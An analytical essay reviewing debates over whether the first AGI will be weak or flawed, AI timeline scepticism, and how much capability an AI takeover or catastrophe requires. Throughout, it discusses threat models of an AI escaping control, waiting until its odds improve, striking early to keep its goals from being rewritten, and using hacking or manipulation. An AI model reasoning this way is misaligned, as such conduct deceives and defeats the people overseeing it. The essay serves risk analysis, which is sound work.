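In the same answer, the writer adds that a childlike AGI could directly use existing superhuman programs. People have to operate these programs through a screen and keyboard, but an AI might have them built in and use them as automatically as people focus their eyes. It might therefore outwit people even if its general reasoning were no better than a chimpanzee's. It could also run faster. At 100 times human speed, it would have a century of thinking time each year and might find a way past whatever was holding it back within a decade or two. The writer guesses that going from the first AGI to one as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees would take between zero and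 20 years.

The argument about speed is the weakest part of this answer. Extra thinking time helps only a mind that can tell its good ideas from its bad ones and build on the good ones. A ten-year-old would learn a great deal in a century, but mainly because the child's mind would mature. The argument about tools is stronger, since an AGI with a child's judgement could probably still do arithmetic as well as a calculator and retrieve facts as well as a search engine.

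In *The bullseye framework* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal imagines a similar combination but finds it reassuring. The essay points out that Olympic triathlon winners are rarely champions at running, cycling or swimming alone, and that a relay team of the three champions would easily beat them. The best AI might likewise be a team of specialised programs, with a general system to hand out the work. The general system might not be very clever, and people could replace it without losing much if it misbehaved. Since 2023, however, single general-purpose models have become strong at mathematics, programming and finding security flaws, so specialisation seems to matter less than titotal expected, at least for work done on a computer.

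### Able to attack but not to win

In 2022, titotal predicted that the first AGI would be "a buggy mess". All complex software has bugs and all people have mental flaws, so titotal thinks people should expect AGI to be flawed too unless they have a very good reason not to. Developers will fix the flaws that affect a system's main job, but others will remain. Similarly, the world chess champion Bobby Fischer believed wild conspiracy theories that never harmed his chess.

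AI safety researchers often worry that a system that behaves well in training will behave badly in unfamiliar situations. titotal argues that we should expect its competence to break down there too. If an AI designed to make paperclips turned against people, it would need to understand geopolitics, and nobody would have tested or corrected that understanding.

An AI could try to correct its own flaws, but it would have to use its flawed mind to do so. titotal gives the example of an AI that is almost completely certain the Earth is flat. Contrary evidence would lead it to believe in ever more elaborate conspiracies. In probability theory, no amount of evidence can change a belief held with probability exactly 1.

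titotal distinguishes two levels of ability. At the lower one, an AI can escape and attack humanity. At the much higher one, it can win. Winning would require many difficult and very different steps, against people who control most of the world's resources and can survive without electricity. titotal therefore expects a great many systems to reach the lower level before any reaches the higher one, so that failed attacks come first and serve as warnings.

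A simple calculation shows why the gap could be large and why it might close quickly. Suppose an attack has ten steps that must all work, and the AI has a 90% chance of success at each. Its overall chance is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 20 steps, the chance is about 12%. But if its reliability at each step rises to 99%, its chance over 20 steps rises to about 82%. Two systems that look similar on ordinary tasks could therefore have very different chances of completing a long attack.

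An AI that knew its own weaknesses might wait. Commenters on titotal's 2022 essay point out that even psychopaths tend to hold back from crime until they think they can get away with it. One adds that a system that could not do a backflip would choose a plan that didn't need one, or persuade people to train it to do backflips.

titotal replies that waiting is risky too, because a more powerful AI with different goals might come along. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of winning now and would have a 50% chance in two years. It does better to wait unless it thinks there is more than an 80% chance that something will stop it in the meantime. A commenter on *The bullseye framework* doubts that such a desperate AI should reassure anyone. If the coming rivals are also hostile to people, the failed attack gives very little warning. If they are friendly, people would probably have been safe anyway.

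The commenter leaves out two cases that support titotal's argument. First, an AI might act early, even with no rival near, because its developers were about to rewrite its goals. This applies only to an AI that cares about keeping its present goals, and titotal doubts that most AIs will. Second, an AI with poor judgement might overestimate its chances of success. One participant in a later LessWrong discussion gives about a 30% chance that the first AIs capable of really dangerous things will be much worse than humans at learning from their mistakes.

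Another reply is that by the time an AGI works well enough to be useful, its developers will have removed enough bugs to make it a threat. Go programs, for example, went from beating some good players to beating the best within months. titotal answers that Go programs could practise against themselves at machine speed. Self-driving cars have taken far longer than expected because they must handle rare events, and data on those events arrives only as fast as people drive. An AGI would have no training data at all for running a secret worldwide conspiracy.

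But companies may provide much of that training without meaning to. As another commenter on *The bullseye framework* points out, companies will want AI that can plan strategy, persuade people, defend computer networks and run large organisations. Most of these skills would also help an AI take over the world. This is the best objection to titotal's argument, because it means a takeover would not be such an unfamiliar task.

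A third person argued that no human is among the best at all of those skills, so no single AI will be either. The commenter replied that GPT-4 was better than GPT-3 at almost everything, whereas people usually improve in only a few areas at a time. They eventually agreed that one AI might surpass every human at all of these skills without surpassing every other AI. People would then be relying on other AI systems for protection, rather than on the attacker's faults.

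A faulty system can still be hard to beat, because a fault protects people only if they can find and exploit it in time. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes positions that the chess program rates as winning because it has extra pieces, although a beginner can see that those pieces are useless. Stockfish still beats every human, because its opponents rarely manage to reach such positions.

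How capable an AI must be to win also depends on how well people defend themselves. titotal expects them to use extreme measures against a serious threat. Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that the response may be extremely incompetent, and concludes that researchers spend too little time on disasters that very limited AI could cause. He cites the AI industry's poor safety culture as evidence.

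titotal is probably right that there is a gap between being able to attack and being able to win, since trying something is nearly always easier than succeeding. But nobody has measured how wide it is. In 2023, titotal believed that AGI was many decades away, which would leave plenty of time for failed attacks and better defences. If AI improves quickly, developers may cross the gap in one or two new models.

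### A good engineer with poor judgement

*The first AGI may be a good engineer but bad strategist* (Knight Lee, 2024) argues that AI will learn engineering sooner than strategy because engineering is easier to check. A simulation can show whether a bridge design holds up, but finding out whether a long-term decision was wise requires letting the AI make it and then waiting for years. Developers can correct an AI's judgement while it is obviously worse than their own, but after that they have little basis for correcting it.

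Evolution gave humans the opposite strengths. Good judgement helped prehistoric people survive in every generation, whereas only one person had to invent a better spear for others to copy it. Lee compares engineering with mental arithmetic. By some estimates the brain does more than a quadrillion operations a second, yet people struggle to add two seven-digit numbers in their heads because their ancestors never needed to. People may be almost as inefficient at engineering without noticing, because every other animal is worse.

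In a comment, Seth Herd replies that people get most of their wisdom from stories of other people's successes and failures, which an AI can study faster. Lee agrees but doubts that these stories help much, because people pass on the ones that are surprising or that confirm what they already believe. Someone could therefore study history for decades and still judge new situations badly. Herd thinks a machine might instead have some nasty blind spots if it lacks the instinctive sense of danger that evolution gave humans.

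Lee's prediction about engineering has held up fairly well. In late 2024, Lee thought AI was still equally poor at engineering and wisdom. AI has since become very good at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. There is no comparable evidence about long-term judgement, as we would expect if Lee's argument is right.

Lee thinks the first AGI could still be dangerous even if it is a poor strategist. A machine that could build self-replicating robots might take over the world with no more strategic skill than a chatbot. It might also build a second AGI that was a better strategist, and carelessly give it different goals from its own. But poor strategy would make the first AGI easier to control, and Lee hopes people could then use its engineering skill to work out how to make later systems safe.

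A related argument from 2026 is that even a superintelligence will make mistakes whenever it tries something new. Books can teach it facts, but skill comes from trying things and failing, and an AI attempting something nobody has done has no earlier failures to learn from. The argument's proponent thinks this fallibility makes superintelligence more dangerous. Mistakes might protect people from a deliberate attack for a while, but killing them would not stay difficult for long. After that, the AI could still destroy them by accident, for instance in an advanced physics experiment.

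One critic replies that existing data may already contain most of what an AI needs to do many things no human has tried. The AI might also be able to try many plans at once when only one has to work. If it tried 100 independent plans, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 63%. A plan with 20 steps, by contrast, needs every step to go right. The advantage of trying many plans depends heavily on whether a failed plan would alert people and ruin the others.

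Lee thinks an AI will make almost no mistakes once it is intelligent enough, because it could practise in simulations. A simulation of a material may contain millions of atoms, but atoms of the same kind all follow the same rules, so getting the rules right takes relatively little data. The AI could then build up from simulating atoms to simulating molecules, cells, people and whole societies.

titotal, whose job is simulating physical systems, had explained in 2023 why this is so difficult. The equation that governs electrons in atoms is well known, but solving it exactly for even a few atoms can take more memory than there are atoms in the universe. Physicists use approximations instead, and more computing power does not guarantee that these become as accurate as they need to be. The only way to find out is to do an experiment. If titotal is right, an AI would have to test some of its plans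 in the real world, where it could fail and people might notice.

### The claim that AGI is already here

Some people think weak AGI arrived years ago. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the chatbots of that year with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow, unreliable and hard to use, but unlike earlier machines it could run almost any kind of program. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig admit that chatbots invent references, repeat biases and make arithmetic mistakes, but they expect later systems to fix such flaws, as later computers fixed ENIAC's.

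They argue that chatbots are general because they can discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task, work with images and sound as well as text, use dozens of languages, and learn a new task from instructions or a few examples. They consider this last ability especially important. Engineers decide in advance what a narrow system will do, whereas a chatbot can attempt anything a user can describe.

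Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also deny that general intelligence appears suddenly. They cite work by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo on tests that give no credit for partly correct answers. Suppose a model has to get all five digits of an answer right. If it gets each digit right half the time, it will answer about 3% of the questions correctly. At 90% per digit it will answer 59% correctly, and at 99% it will answer 95% correctly. Steady improvement on each digit can therefore look like a sudden leap in the score. This weakens the case for a generality threshold, but many real tasks, such as entering the account number for a payment, give no partial credit either.

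The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed the claim that AGI already exists in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), comparing it with Marvin Minsky's belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision. Marcus thinks that a robust general intelligence needs machinery for manipulating symbols according to rules, and that chatbots don't understand what they say. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that chatbots differ so much from human minds that some of their defects are incurable. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reply that a system which passes a good enough test is intelligent however it works, and that anyone who disagrees should improve the test. The mathematical results of 2026 support their reply, at least for reasoning.

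Reliability is a more serious problem for their claim. They discuss a test proposed by the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an AI has to turn $100,000 into $1 million online. They think the chatbots of 2023 could in principle do every part of the job, from researching products to negotiating with manufacturers, but could not yet be trusted to plan and complete all of it. Many people think general intelligence requires that ability. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, by Morris and colleagues, introduces AGI as AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks, and rates the same chatbots only as "emerging". The two papers agree about what these systems could do and differ mainly over whether that counts as AGI.

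In the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist go further and argue that AI has already reached human level. Johnson, writing for the University of California, explains that they divide the evidence into three tiers: passing the Turing test, performing like an expert, and surpassing every human. They think AI has reached the first two, and that general intelligence doesn't require the third, since no human has reached it either.

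For the first tier, they cite an experiment from March 2025 in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because judges who find a machine more human than people are probably responding to its style. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig themselves warn that people mistake fluent speech for intelligence, and name the effect after Chauncey Gardiner, the simple-minded hero of *Being There*, whom everyone takes for a sage.

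The evidence for the second tier is better because a charming conversational style cannot explain it. Briefly's *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* quotes the article's list, which includes gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, help in proving new theorems, and scientific hypotheses that experiments later confirmed.

But they are all examples of AI at its best, and generality also depends on how it does on other tasks. Examiners can assume that a person who passes a medical exam knows a good deal that was not on the paper. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig point out that this assumption fails for AI, because developers often train it on very similar questions. A long list of successes therefore cannot show that a system is competent at most things unless someone also looks for its failures.

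Chen and colleagues accuse their opponents of always predicting that AI will fail at tasks just beyond those it has already managed, which they call "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism". This is a fair criticism of anyone who invents a new requirement each time AI meets the old one, but not of people who said in advance what they would accept, such as an AI that could learn an unfamiliar job over several months and then do it reliably.

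If Agüera y Arcas and Norvig are right, the first AGI was weak and faulty, and it spread around the world and improved for several years without causing a catastrophe. If Chen and colleagues are right, AI has also passed human level without causing one. Yudkowsky could accept both descriptions and remain just as worried, because he fears a deeper generality than these systems had in 2023, and calling them AGI would not help him estimate how far away that is.

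## The case that human-level generality is harder than expected

An AI system reaches parity with people when it can do nearly every kind of cognitive work as well as professionals do. Many researchers who accept that today's systems are general in a weak sense expect parity to take much longer than AI companies predict. They think current methods lack something that human workers rely on, and that more of the same training will supply it slowly or not at all.

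Hardly any sceptics think human-level AI is impossible. Human brains already work at that level on about 20 watts, so physics allows it. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who became one of the best-known sceptics of 2025, still expected AGI within ten or twenty years. The argument is over how long it will take and what people have to discover first.

### Learning on the job

Patel (2025) argued that big companies had not rebuilt their work around language models because it is hard to get humanlike labour out of them. He thought the main problem was that the models do not learn on the job. A model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, or weights, which developers normally stop adjusting before release. If they simply kept training the model, new lessons would overwrite old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that the brain avoids this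 with two systems. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly and keeps them fairly separate, while the neocortex changes gradually.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher told her that this was a textbook problem and that he could easily train a model to do it. Patel replies that it would not be worth building a new training process for each laboratory's way of preparing slides and for every other small task. He argues that a human assistant learns such tasks from a few words of correction, and that most jobs involve a hundred of them a day. He guessed that it would be another five to ten years before AI could learn on the job as well as people do.

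A model may not need to change its weights to learn on the job, because it can also draw on its context, the text and other material in front of it while it works. If six months of experience fitted into the context, the model could become as useful as an employee with six months on the job. Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, doubts this will work at scale. The context keeps growing, whereas people compress what they learn, which helps them apply it elsewhere. Models also tend to do worse as the context gets longer. Anthropic's Dario Amodei told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on short contexts and then run it on long ones. Patel takes this as a hint that practice at short tasks doesn't automatically produce skill at long ones.

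The strongest version of the argument, that AI agents would be of little use until they could learn continually, soon proved wrong. In December 2025, programmers began letting Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 do substantial projects on its own. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, knew of no progress on continual learning that could explain the change. He attributed it to more training, which made mistakes at each step rare enough that handing over a well-specified task became quicker than doing it oneself. Continual learning may still matter for work that nobody can specify in advance, which includes much of what an experienced employee does.

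### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI puzzles, distinguishes skill from intelligence. A system can become skilled at almost anything with enough practice, so he measures intelligence by how efficiently it learns new skills. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that the pursuit of ever-larger models blurred this distinction. In the abstract of his late 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet wrote that large-scale pretraining, the stage in which models learn from huge amounts of text, had "plateaued on true generalization". Patel estimates that language models are about a millionth as efficient as humans in training.

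For a few months in 2026, the evidence seemed to support Chollet. ARC-AGI-3, released in March, consists of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. People solved all 135 games. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, every leading model scored below 1%. The scoring is severe because it squares the ratio of human actions to AI actions. A model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 gets 1% for that level, not 10%.

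But the models also failed to understand the games. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes a game in which Claude Opus 4.7 found that one action turned a container and another poured paint, but never worked out that it had to line up the container first to copy the target picture. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade classic *Breakout* and wasted its moves following the wrong rules.

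By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra took fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which is Chollet's organisation, had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games it could solve. Astra's results show that language models, after their enormously inefficient training, can learn some unfamiliar tasks at least as efficiently as people.

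It is less clear how far this ability extends. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and developers had known the format since the spring. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than the previous model on one game that combined rules in an unusual way. Chollet's argument is now strongest for skills that take months to learn and have little training data.

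### The physical world

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks language models are the wrong route to AGI. A small child learns how things fall, spill and break by watching and handling them, while a language model learns this mostly from descriptions. Much of what people know about the physical world never gets written down. LeCun argues that planning requires an internal model that predicts the results of actions, and that AI should learn one from video and other sensory data. As Astral Codex Ten points out, he still thinks the first AGI may use deep learning, so he disagrees with the big laboratories less than it seems.

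The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can do advanced abstract work without much experience of the physical world. Robots are a better test of LeCun's view. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, but mostly in limited settings. They can do little of the work of nurses or general repairers, even in highly controlled settings.

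Patel, like Byrnes, thinks the main obstacle is robots' software, because people quickly learn to operate robots by remote control. If so, better learning methods could bring rapid progress. But robots would also have to become much cheaper. Anthropic finds that robots can compete with human workers on cost for only 0.3% of job tasks, and that this share would take 40 years to reach 10% if prices kept falling at their past rate. Many definitions of AGI leave out physical work, so a system could meet them long before robots replaced nurses.

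### Rare cases and self-driving cars

Self-driving cars show how long the last part of a job can take. Suppose a car has to make 1,000 decisions a day. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it makes about one mistake a day. To make one mistake about every three years, it has to get 99.9999% right. Most of the remaining mistakes involve rare events, such as a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and data on these events accumulates slowly.

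Companies have dealt with this partly by making the job easier. They run driverless taxis only in chosen areas, and remote staff help when a car gets stuck. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving AI from 2017 to 2022, said in October 2025 that the problem was nowhere near solved, because companies had to some extent moved the human out of sight. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *A Cascade of Conscientiousness* still described the cars as driving in "a handful of American cities".

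Waymo, the leading operator, has published data indicating that its cars crash less often than human drivers. This is strong evidence that they are safe where they operate, but a car can be safe and still be unable to drive everywhere a person can. Similarly, AI may do most of a lawyer's or manager's work for years before it can replace them.

### The cost of computing

In a 2025 interview with Patel, the AI researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued for much longer timelines than most people in the industry did. Erdil expected it to take about 30 years to fully automate remote work. He thought people who predicted this for 2027 or 2030 were just extending trend lines.

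A trend in AI ability can continue only as long as its causes do, and one of the main causes has been rapid growth in the computing used for training. Wiblin expects the AI industry to be using a huge fraction of the world's new chips and memory by 2030. After that, the industry could no longer grow by taking chips from makers of phones and games consoles. Progress through reinforcement learning may require especially large increases in computing. Patel cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that developers would need about a million times as much reinforcement learning to get an improvement comparable to a new generation of GPT.

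AI might escape this limit by finding ways to use the same chips far more efficiently. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gives a 10–20% chance that this will produce runaway improvement within three years. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, puts the chance above 50% and expects weaknesses such as inefficient learning to "melt away" once AI research is fully automated. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is much earlier than he estimated in 2025 but still 14 years away.

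The cost of running AI has turned out to be a weaker objection. In January 2026, Wiblin argued that models were improving largely because they spent longer on each question, and that they might soon cost more than the people they replaced. He withdrew the argument after Redwood Research found that AI's cost of completing software tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost, even as the tasks got longer.

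Unfamiliar problems can still be expensive for AI systems. Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $19,000, which would be about $140 a game even if the test had included all 135 games. Human players earned about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 if they finished it. But if costs fall fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, that gap would close in about a year and a half.

### Why progress on testable tasks may not spread

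Most of these arguments would matter less if training on mathematics and programming also made AI good at everything else. Developers train models on these subjects by having them try problems many times, checking the results automatically and reinforcing whatever led to success. Wiblin reports that the amount of feedback available on a task seems to be the best predictor of how quickly AI will improve at it.

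Patel adds that a task has to be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can practise it from the same starting point. AI has been slow to learn tasks like ordering from a website, even though the results are easy to check. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of the same software to repair, but Amazon will block a thousand agents that keep trying the same checkout page. Developers can get round this by building imitation websites, which better programming agents should make cheaper.

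Elections, court cases and new companies are much harder to simulate than programming tasks. A thousand attempts at a one-hour programming task take an hour if run in parallel, but a thousand attempts to build a company over five years would require a thousand real companies, each with different customers and luck. Even then, nobody could rerun a company with a single decision changed to find out whether that decision had mattered.

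Real businesses run by AI have had mixed results. Andon Labs had an AI called Mona manage a café in Stockholm. Wiblin reports that Mona arranged electricity and managed two baristas, but sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food, and bought 120 eggs for a café that had no way to cook them. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Most new cafés fail under human managers too, so this shows weakness rather than complete incompetence. The best models do fairly well on less open-ended office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research institute, and the best ones scored 65% on average.

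Amodei expects AI skills to spread from tasks that developers can check to tasks that they can't. He says models already show plenty of ability on the second kind, according to the blogger TheZvi in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*. TheZvi mostly agrees, and adds that many jobs consist largely of parts that can be checked separately. Wiblin thinks nobody outside the laboratories knows how strongly skills spread in this way. AI is improving at both messy and clean work, but we have no common scale for measuring whether the gap between them is closing.

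### How the forecasts have turned out

In March 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. By October, a sceptic on the Effective Altruism Forum was calling the first part "dead wrong". Amodei responded to such criticism by saying that the 90% prediction had come true within Anthropic and some companies it worked with, and in February 2026 he acknowledged that it was not yet true overall. TheZvi still considers the forecast clearly wrong, and he is right, since Amodei had not limited it to a few companies. Even the narrower claim is doubtful, because Anthropic said Claude wrote 80% of its merged code in mid-2026, at least nine months after the deadline.

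Other optimists have made similar mistakes. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that AI would outperform radiologists within five years and that hospitals should stop training them, but radiologists were still in demand nearly a decade later. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved in a satisfying way in 2026, but in late November of that year Patel still described the models as lacking basic learning abilities.

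Some optimistic forecasts did come true. In July 2026, when the best official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* noted that the trend would bring AI close to a perfect score by the end of the year. Astra reached that level in September, helped by the software that preserved its reasoning. In the forum discussion about Amodei's forecast, someone offered to bet that AI would combine published mathematics into new proofs within two years. The sceptic replied that language models were only helping mathematicians search, and would have to produce proofs themselves to count as having new ideas. Language models did so within a year. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) describes hundreds of important results, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

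Sceptics have been wrong about other tasks too. Karpathy said in October 2025 that it would take about a decade to make AI agents work properly. Two months later, he called the new programming agents a "powerful alien tool" and said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Chollet's prediction held up for longer. According to ARC Prize, he suspected in 2019 that existing methods could not easily beat his original puzzles. The puzzles stayed hard for about five years, until models that reason at length before answering made rapid progress on them. Opus 5 scored 97.5% in July 2026.

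AI has tended to learn tasks that sceptics thought it could not, but it has been slower to take over whole jobs than optimists expected. Patel wrote in December 2025 that models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Even this now looks a little too sceptical, because he expected AI companies to be earning hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, and Wiblin reports that Anthropic's revenue had already reached an annual rate of $47 billion by May 2026.

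In 2025, Patel found it "super implausible" that an AI without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give AI that ability. He has since changed his mind, and now expects superintelligence by 2030. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says that current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot be his video editor. But he no longer believes that AI must learn as people do before it can automate AI research. He argues that much of that research is easy to check, and that better learning methods tend to work in many fields, as with the transformer, which was invented for translation.

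Arvind Narayanan of Princeton remains more sceptical. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), he takes self-improving AI seriously but thinks that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. His view is compatible with the results of 2026, which overturned claims that language models could not do original mathematics, work alone on long programming projects or learn unfamiliar games efficiently. Evidence from robots, self-driving cars and work with slow feedback still supports the case for a long delay.

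### What a long delay would mean for danger

Suppose AI becomes expert at hacking in 2027, at running a long secret campaign in 2035, and at teaching small children in 2045. If teaching is the last skill it needs for parity with humans, it reaches parity in 2045. But an attack that requires only hacking becomes possible in 2027, and one that also requires a long secret campaign becomes possible in 2035. If teaching is so hard that AI doesn't master it until 2060, parity comes 15 years later, but both attacks still become possible in the same years as before.

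If the sceptics are right about why progress is slow, some dangerous skills will probably come early. Breaking into a computer system gives clear feedback, and many copies of a model can practise on the same software. Wiblin lists cybersecurity, programming and machine learning among the things AI is best at. Skills such as winning elections or running a large organisation are much harder to practise, so a long delay is more reassuring about takeovers that depend on them than about takeovers that depend on hacking.

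Rare cases are also less of a problem in hacking than in driving. A self-driving taxi has to handle whatever it meets on the road, while a hacker can try thousands of systems and skip the ones that are too difficult.

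## The case that serious danger comes before human level

If dangerous skills can arrive years before AI reaches human level, the first AI able to cause a catastrophe may be mediocre at most other things. In 2022, a contributor to the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, gave a more general reason to expect a limited system to cause the catastrophe. Humans are probably about the least intelligent species that could have built a civilisation, and the contributor expects the first AI able to wipe people out to be similarly close to the minimum capability needed. By this argument, if more capable systems are harder to make, developers will make one that can barely kill everyone before they make one that could do it easily, and humanity will die out before anyone builds superintelligence.

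The argument implies only that the first system past the danger threshold will be just past it. Whether that system would be weaker than a person depends on what a catastrophe requires, since the threshold could be below human level or well above it.

### How far past the threshold

How far the first system past a threshold overshoots it depends on how much better each new model is than the last. Suppose each model is r times as capable as the one before, and the threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between two consecutive models on a logarithmic scale. The first model past the threshold then exceeds it by a factor of rᵘ, where u is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The median of u is ½, so the median overshoot is a factor of √r.

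| Ability of each model relative to the last (r) | Median overshoot | Overshoot in the most extreme tenth of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | at least 1.09 |
| 2 | 1.4 | at least 1.9 |
| 10 | 3.2 | at least 7.9 |

Evolution takes tiny steps, so its r is barely above 1. AI developers take bigger ones. A commenter on the 2022 argument points out that nobody trained a model 90% as large as GPT-3 before training GPT-3 itself. When training runs are very expensive, it makes more sense to double a model's size than to make it 1% bigger. The contributor replied that such big steps belong to a period of easy gains and will shrink once progress gets harder. Competition also makes the steps smaller. If two developers each release models four times as capable as their last, and they take turns at regular intervals, the best available model only doubles in capability with each release.

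This calculation leaves out a lot. For one thing, "twice as capable" has no agreed meaning. Developers can measure a model's size and the computing used to train it, but ten times the computing does not make a model ten times as good at any particular task.

The calculation also assumes that catastrophe follows as soon as a system can cause one. But the system might have harmless goals, people might not try to misuse it, or a hostile system might wait. The same commenter imagines a hostile AI that could cut its risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million by improving itself for another week. Delay makes the overshoot larger. If developers release three more models before one does harm, the median overshoot rises from √r to r³·⁵, which is about 11 when r is 2.

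Delay is also the weakest point in the comparison with humans. Human brains changed very little in the 10,000 or so years between the first farms and the first spacecraft, so a species barely capable of developing advanced technology had time to do it all itself. AI companies, however, release new models every few months. A catastrophe that took two years to prepare would more likely be caused by a later, stronger system than by the first one capable of it.

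### If self-improvement comes first

The commenter's main objection is that AI would cross the self-improvement threshold before the danger threshold, because making an AI slightly better takes roughly the ability of a good AI researcher, whereas destroying humanity takes more. A system that could improve itself would therefore go far beyond the danger threshold, just as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction the first uranium pile that can deliver a lethal dose of radiation can deliver many times that dose.

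The commenter imagines an AI that could destroy the world in a year if it stopped improving and started now. After a day of self-improvement it could do so in a week, and after another day in an hour, so attacking at the first opportunity would be pointless. The commenter challenges anyone to name a way for AI to wipe out humanity that wouldn't require enough intelligence for substantial self-improvement.

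The contributor replies that self-improvement may not continue without limit. An AI could make itself good enough to wipe people out and then run out of improvements, as happens in Yudkowsky's model when k is below 1. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code without setting off an intelligence explosion, so being able to help improve AI is not enough to improve it without limit.

The commenter makes the stronger argument about human extinction. The contributor never names a method that a weak AI could use, and admits that existing dangers such as nuclear weapons and engineered pandemics could not easily kill everyone, at least by themselves. But the commenter accepts that "dumb" AI might crash the stock market, and that a bug in flight software might bring down many planes at once. Neither says much about disasters between these extremes, such as one that kills fifty million people.

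### Crucial capabilities

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, observes that researchers worry about superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have all the mental abilities it needed to take over the world. An AI with those abilities would be just as dangerous even if it were stupid in every other respect.

He calls such an ability a crucial capability. He focuses on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, each of which could do major damage, and assumes there are others. According to the abstract of the book chapter Sotala was summarising, such capabilities could emerge at any point between narrow AI and superintelligence.

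Sotala thinks an AI needs to excel only in the dimensions of intelligence that let it do harm. He therefore sees the fact that intelligence is not a single quantity as a reason for concern, whereas some critics cite it to dismiss fears of superintelligence.

Sotala also distinguishes between two levels of power. A "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a lead large enough to let an AI dominate the world completely. Sotala adds a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten human society with a catastrophe, defined as serious damage around the world and at least ten million deaths. An AI with a major strategic advantage might kill hundreds of millions of people and still be defeated. Such a disaster could also make a worse one more likely, because governments in turmoil find it harder to cooperate and plan, and might fail to contain the next dangerous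 system.

This distinction affects when an AI would turn against people. Like titotal, Sotala thinks an AI that fears a rival may act early, even with little chance of success. It might only be trying to win enough independence to protect itself from stronger AIs, rather than to rule the world.

Sotala argues more broadly that disaster could come by any of several routes. If there were five independent routes, each with a 3% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Proving one route impossible would reduce the total only to about 11%. This is a good answer to people who find flaws in a single detailed story about AI takeover.

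However, this argument works only if the individual routes are plausible, and a long list can make weak arguments look strong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) criticizes discussions of human extinction for containing very few step-by-step accounts of how AI could get from its current abilities to a catastrophe. The routes are also unlikely to be independent. Better computer security, for instance, would obstruct several at once.

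### Defences and delegated power

Sotala doubts that anyone can say what level of skill at biological or cyber attacks is dangerous without describing the defences against them. He adds that very high intelligence is sometimes unnecessary, since ordinary human intelligence would be enough for whoever controls a nuclear power's arsenal to start a world war.

An AI likewise needs less ability if people have already given it power. To cause a blackout from outside, it would have to break into a power company's systems and understand them, but an AI already running the grid might cause one with a single bad decision. For this reason, the contributor who made the 2022 argument expects the danger threshold to fall as people hand more control to automated systems, and cites the simple trading programs involved in the 2010 "flash crash" as an example.

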